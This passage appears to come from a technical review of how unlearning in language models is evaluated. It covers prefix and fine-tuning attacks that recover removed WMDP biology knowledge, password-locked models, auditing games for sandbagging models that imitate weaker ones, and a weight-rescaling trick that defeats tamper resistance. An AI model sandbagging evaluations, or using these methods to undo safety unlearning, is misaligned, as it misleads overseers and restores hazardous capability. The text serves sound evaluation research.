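- Shuffling the options after the search would defeat a prefix that stored letters, but not one that released knowledge.
- Leaving half of the test out of the overfitting would show whether the prefix helped only with questions that the copy had memorised.

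### Choosing a letter and writing the answer

The way a tester reads the model's answer matters too. Łucki and colleagues used the most probable letter. Another method ignores the letters and compares the probabilities of the answers' full texts. For an answer a with |a| tokens and a question q, the score is

(1 / |a|) · log P(a | q)

Dividing by the answer's length keeps short answers from scoring higher just because they contain fewer tokens. A third method is to let the model write freely and then check what it wrote.

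Feng and colleagues found that the attacked model scored 53.9% when they graded its answer letters but only 26.3% when they graded its written answers. Fine-tuning attacks also produced a gap. They restored the letter score to about its original level, but the written-answer score did not recover in the same way, especially after unlearning with NPO.

The score of 26.3% should be compared with the original model's score on the same task, which is probably well below its letter score, so 26.3% may not be a complete failure. O'Brien and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has not unlearned anything, scored 72.4% by letter on the full test. It scored 46.3% when they compared answer texts without showing the options, on the 1,076 questions suited to that method.

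The rest of the gap has at least two possible explanations. The prefix may have supplied the answer letters, which take far fewer bits than written answers, or it may have recovered knowledge only in the format that the search used. Either way, a recovered letter score overstates what an attacker could get the model to explain.

Feng and colleagues also recommend a measure that takes the length of the prompt into account. The adversarial compression ratio is

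tokens in the output / tokens in the shortest prompt found that produces it

If a five-token prompt produces a 20-token answer, the ratio of answer length to prompt length is 4, and the model must have contributed something, even if only its knowledge of common patterns in English. For written biology answers, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. Unlearning made the answers harder to extract, but at least half of them were still longer than the prompts needed to elicit them. Feng and colleagues regard a high ratio as strong evidence that a model holds a text, and a low ratio as inconclusive.

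### Learning about people who do not exist

Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because practice on some questions can improve a model's score on others. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so had never encountered these people. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on others rose significantly. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

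Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark, but there may be a simpler cause. With ten questions per author, a random split would put the same author in both sets, and one fact about a person can help a model guess another. They do not report splitting the questions by author.

In Hu and colleagues' control, which used written answers, a fresh copy of Phi-1.5 never produced a missing book title. The difference may come from the answer format, because a model can pick the most plausible of four options in a multiple-choice question without knowing anything about an author.

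### Abilities locked behind a password

A researcher can also hide an ability on purpose and see which methods find it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with a billion weights. The ability is certainly still there, because the password brings it back.

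The password was an ordinary sentence that contained no information about how to solve the problems. This shows that a short string can restore a complex ability without supplying it, at least when training has made the ability depend on that string.

Greenblatt and colleagues also propose that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional counts as reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary does not. An optimised string is harder to classify because nobody can read it to see what it provides.

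Researchers tried to unlock password-locked models without the password by fine-tuning them on correct solutions. For programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. One worked example cannot teach a model to program, so nearly all of the recovered ability must have been there already.

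Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. On two of the four tasks, training on the weak model's answers slightly improved accuracy. The locked model could hardly have learned anything from those answers, so further training seems to have partly weakened the lock.

Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, but only if the locked model sometimes gave a correct answer that training could reward. It did poorly in mathematics, where the imitated model was almost always wrong.

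These results may overstate how easy it is to find hidden abilities in other models. A password is a simple condition, and the training that locked the model also taught it to give strong answers when the password appeared. This may make the hidden ability easier to bring out than one hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that small models that learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through fine-tuning. They consider their models a poor fit for testing prompts, because they made no special effort to make the lock resistant to jailbreaks.

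### Testers who did not know the answer

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by not telling the testers which models were sandbagging. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in an evaluation. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless they received a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

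In 160 hours of work, without training the models, the testers classified one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. They relied heavily on prompting and reading transcripts, and both failed when a sandbagger had learned to imitate a real, weaker model.

The testers then had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct demonstration from the evaluation fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, which agrees with Greenblatt and colleagues. Training on tasks where the models had not been underperforming did not work, so fine-tuning can unlock suppressed performance much less broadly than the earlier results suggested.

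Even so, the testers classified only two of the five models correctly, because fine-tuning sometimes improved the harmless ones as well. It was easier to recover an ability than to prove that it had been suppressed. Unlearning presents the same difficulty, since part of a higher score after fine-tuning may be an improvement that any model would show. With only five models and one team of testers, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often such mistakes would occur in general.

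### Relearning some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test to exclude that kind of improvement. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should not be predictably different.

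Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so they estimate it with an attack. They divide the removed facts at random into five groups, fine-tune the unlearned model on four of them (628 facts) and test it on the fifth (157 facts). The facts must be independent, so that learning some does not help anyone guess the others. The measure is

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

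Both models get the same practice with the format, so the ratio should not reward practice alone.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, including dates of historical events and WMDP questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods. This rate includes correct guesses, so it doesn't mean that retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. But the retraining facts did not contain the test answers, so the high rate is good evidence that most of those answers were still in the weights.

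The control used invented names with random birth years, which nobody could deduce. After retraining on some of these facts, a model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, compared with 25% for guessing. Deeb and Roger chose the learning rate and the number of passes that gave the best accuracy on the test facts, which could explain part of the excess. The excess is small compared with the recoveries they report.

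They also built a model that certainly still held the facts after unlearning. They trained birth years into the first half of the layers, reaching 98% accuracy, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birth years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them restored accuracy on the rest to 83%.

The test does not always find hidden knowledge. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning methods, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. Since no model can score above 100%, a rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, close to that of the model that had never learned the birthdays. Those two methods may have removed most of the information, or they may have hidden each fact separately, so that relearning some would not reveal the others.

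An earlier version of this experiment did appear to recover the birthdays. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they removed the duplicates, most of the recovery for those two methods disappeared. They now warn that experiments on facts taught by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for facts from the original training.

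### Models that never saw the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained several comparison models from scratch without the hazardous material, which most unlearning studies cannot afford to do. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, and the training was done under a computing contract worth $476,000. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, mostly technical terms from virology and related fields. This excluded 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. On test data, the filter caught about 98% of the relevant papers, so the models had seen very little of the material, though perhaps some.

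They also sorted the WMDP biology questions into two groups. The three large models had all answered 405 of them correctly from the options alone, which left 868 without such obvious shortcuts. The scores were:

| Model | All questions | Questions with shortcuts | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

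A model that knows nothing about the subject therefore scores about 40% on this test, not 25%. Many unlearned models score below 30%, so unlearning must have disrupted their use of ordinary cues as well as their knowledge of biology. The first ten points or so of a recovery may come from undoing that disruption.

This changes the estimate for Łucki and colleagues' prefix, which recovered 70% of the score that unlearning had removed. If a version of Zephyr-7B that had never learned the subject would score 40%, the prefix recovered (53.9 − 40) / (64.4 − 40), or 57%, of the knowledge. The 40% comes from a different model, so the exact figure is uncertain, but most of the recovery remains after the correction.

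Lack of practice with multiple-choice questions does not explain the filtered models' low scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained one unfiltered and one filtered model on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. On the test questions without obvious shortcuts, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%.

Attacks on these filtered models help show what an attack can supply. A universal GCG search was less effective against them, on average, than against models protected by Circuit Breakers. Optimised changes to the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores on a version of the test that didn't show the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Training on documents full of deliberately false biology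 often raised the scores too, which is hard to explain as recovered knowledge.

A prompt can supply knowledge as readable text. The filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. An attack on an unlearned model could also supply knowledge this way if its text contained the relevant facts, but a short string tuned on unrelated questions does not contain them.

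Fine-tuning had much less effect on the filtered models than on the others. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if they had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text from the removed subject, which O'Brien and colleagues present as more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods.

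### The same model, learning at a different speed

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple change to one of the filtered models removes much of this advantage. The change rescales numbers used in attention. To calculate how much one token attends to another, the model multiplies a query computed from the first token by a key computed from the second. Queries and keys are lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. If an attacker multiplies every query by 10 and divides every key by 10, their products stay the same, and so do the model's outputs.

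Training does change, because it adjusts the query and the key separately. Let q and k be the two numbers, η the learning rate and g the slope of the loss with respect to their product. One small step of gradient descent changes the product by about

−η · g · (q² + k²)

With q = k = 1, the bracket equals 2. With q = 10 and k = 0.1, it equals about 100, so the product changes about fifty times as fast even though the model starts with the same behaviour. The effect on a whole network is less predictable, because rescaling speeds up some changes and slows down others.

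Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,173 WMDP questions and tested them on 100 others. They repeated each experiment three times, with 293 updates per run:

| Model | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on other questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
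| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, rescaling erased the filtered model's disadvantage. It also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, without removing any of its knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance reported by O'Brien and colleagues is an artefact of how the model's numbers are scaled.

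That conclusion goes further than the results. On questions outside the training set, rescaling closed 8.7 of the 14.7 points between the two models, or 59% of the gap. The remaining six points correspond to six questions, too few to show whether a real difference remains. Rosati and colleagues also compared the rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered model at its ordinary scale, although an attacker could try rescaling both.

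O'Brien and colleagues also used a different attack, fine-tuning on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, whereas this experiment trained directly on test questions, including those with shortcuts. The rescaled model finished at 54.0%, about what Llama 3.3 70B scored without seeing the questions, so it may have learned the test's cues faster without learning much biology.

### Why speed does not measure what remains

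A tester might still hope that slow relearning shows that knowledge is gone. Rosati and colleagues disprove this as a general rule with small examples that anyone can check by hand. In the first, the input X is either −1 or +1, the correct label is the same number, and the model's output is a · X. With a = 0, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the label. The loss on any example is

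½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct. The model had no information about the labels in its output, but it learned the task in a single step because the input already contained what it needed.

The second example shows the opposite failure. A model has one weight, θ, which is also its output, and it learns a secret label of −1 or +1 from one example. With a learning rate of 0.1, this moves θ to −0.1 or +0.1. Training on 50 harmless examples labelled zero then shrinks θ to about −0.0005 or +0.0005. The sign of θ still reveals the secret label exactly, but θ is so close to zero that relearning the label takes almost as long as it would for a model that had never seen it.

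Rosati and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They taught it to recognise two categories of news article and then removed that ability. The unlearned model took an average of 252 updates to recover, while a copy that had never been trained on the task learned it in 75. If speed measured remaining knowledge, the untrained copy would have known more. In a separate comparison with one run each, rescaling cut the unlearned model's recovery from 280 updates to 25, although it left the model's outputs before the attack unchanged.

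This weakens the argument that disproportionately fast recovery proves that knowledge remained, and it weakens even more the argument that slow recovery proves that knowledge was removed. Fast recovery can still be persuasive evidence when the comparison model has the same architecture, scaling and general ability. Slow recovery cannot prove removal, because an attacker may be able to find, with almost no effort, a version of the same model that recovers faster.

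A random birth year is independent of other people's birth years, so if the weights contain no information about it, neither rescaling the model nor teaching it the other birth years can reveal it. When Deeb and Roger recover such facts with accuracy well above that of a model that never learned them, the facts must have been in the weights, however quickly or slowly they were recovered. When they fail to recover them, as they did with two of the unlearning methods, rescaling the model or using a different attack might still recover them.
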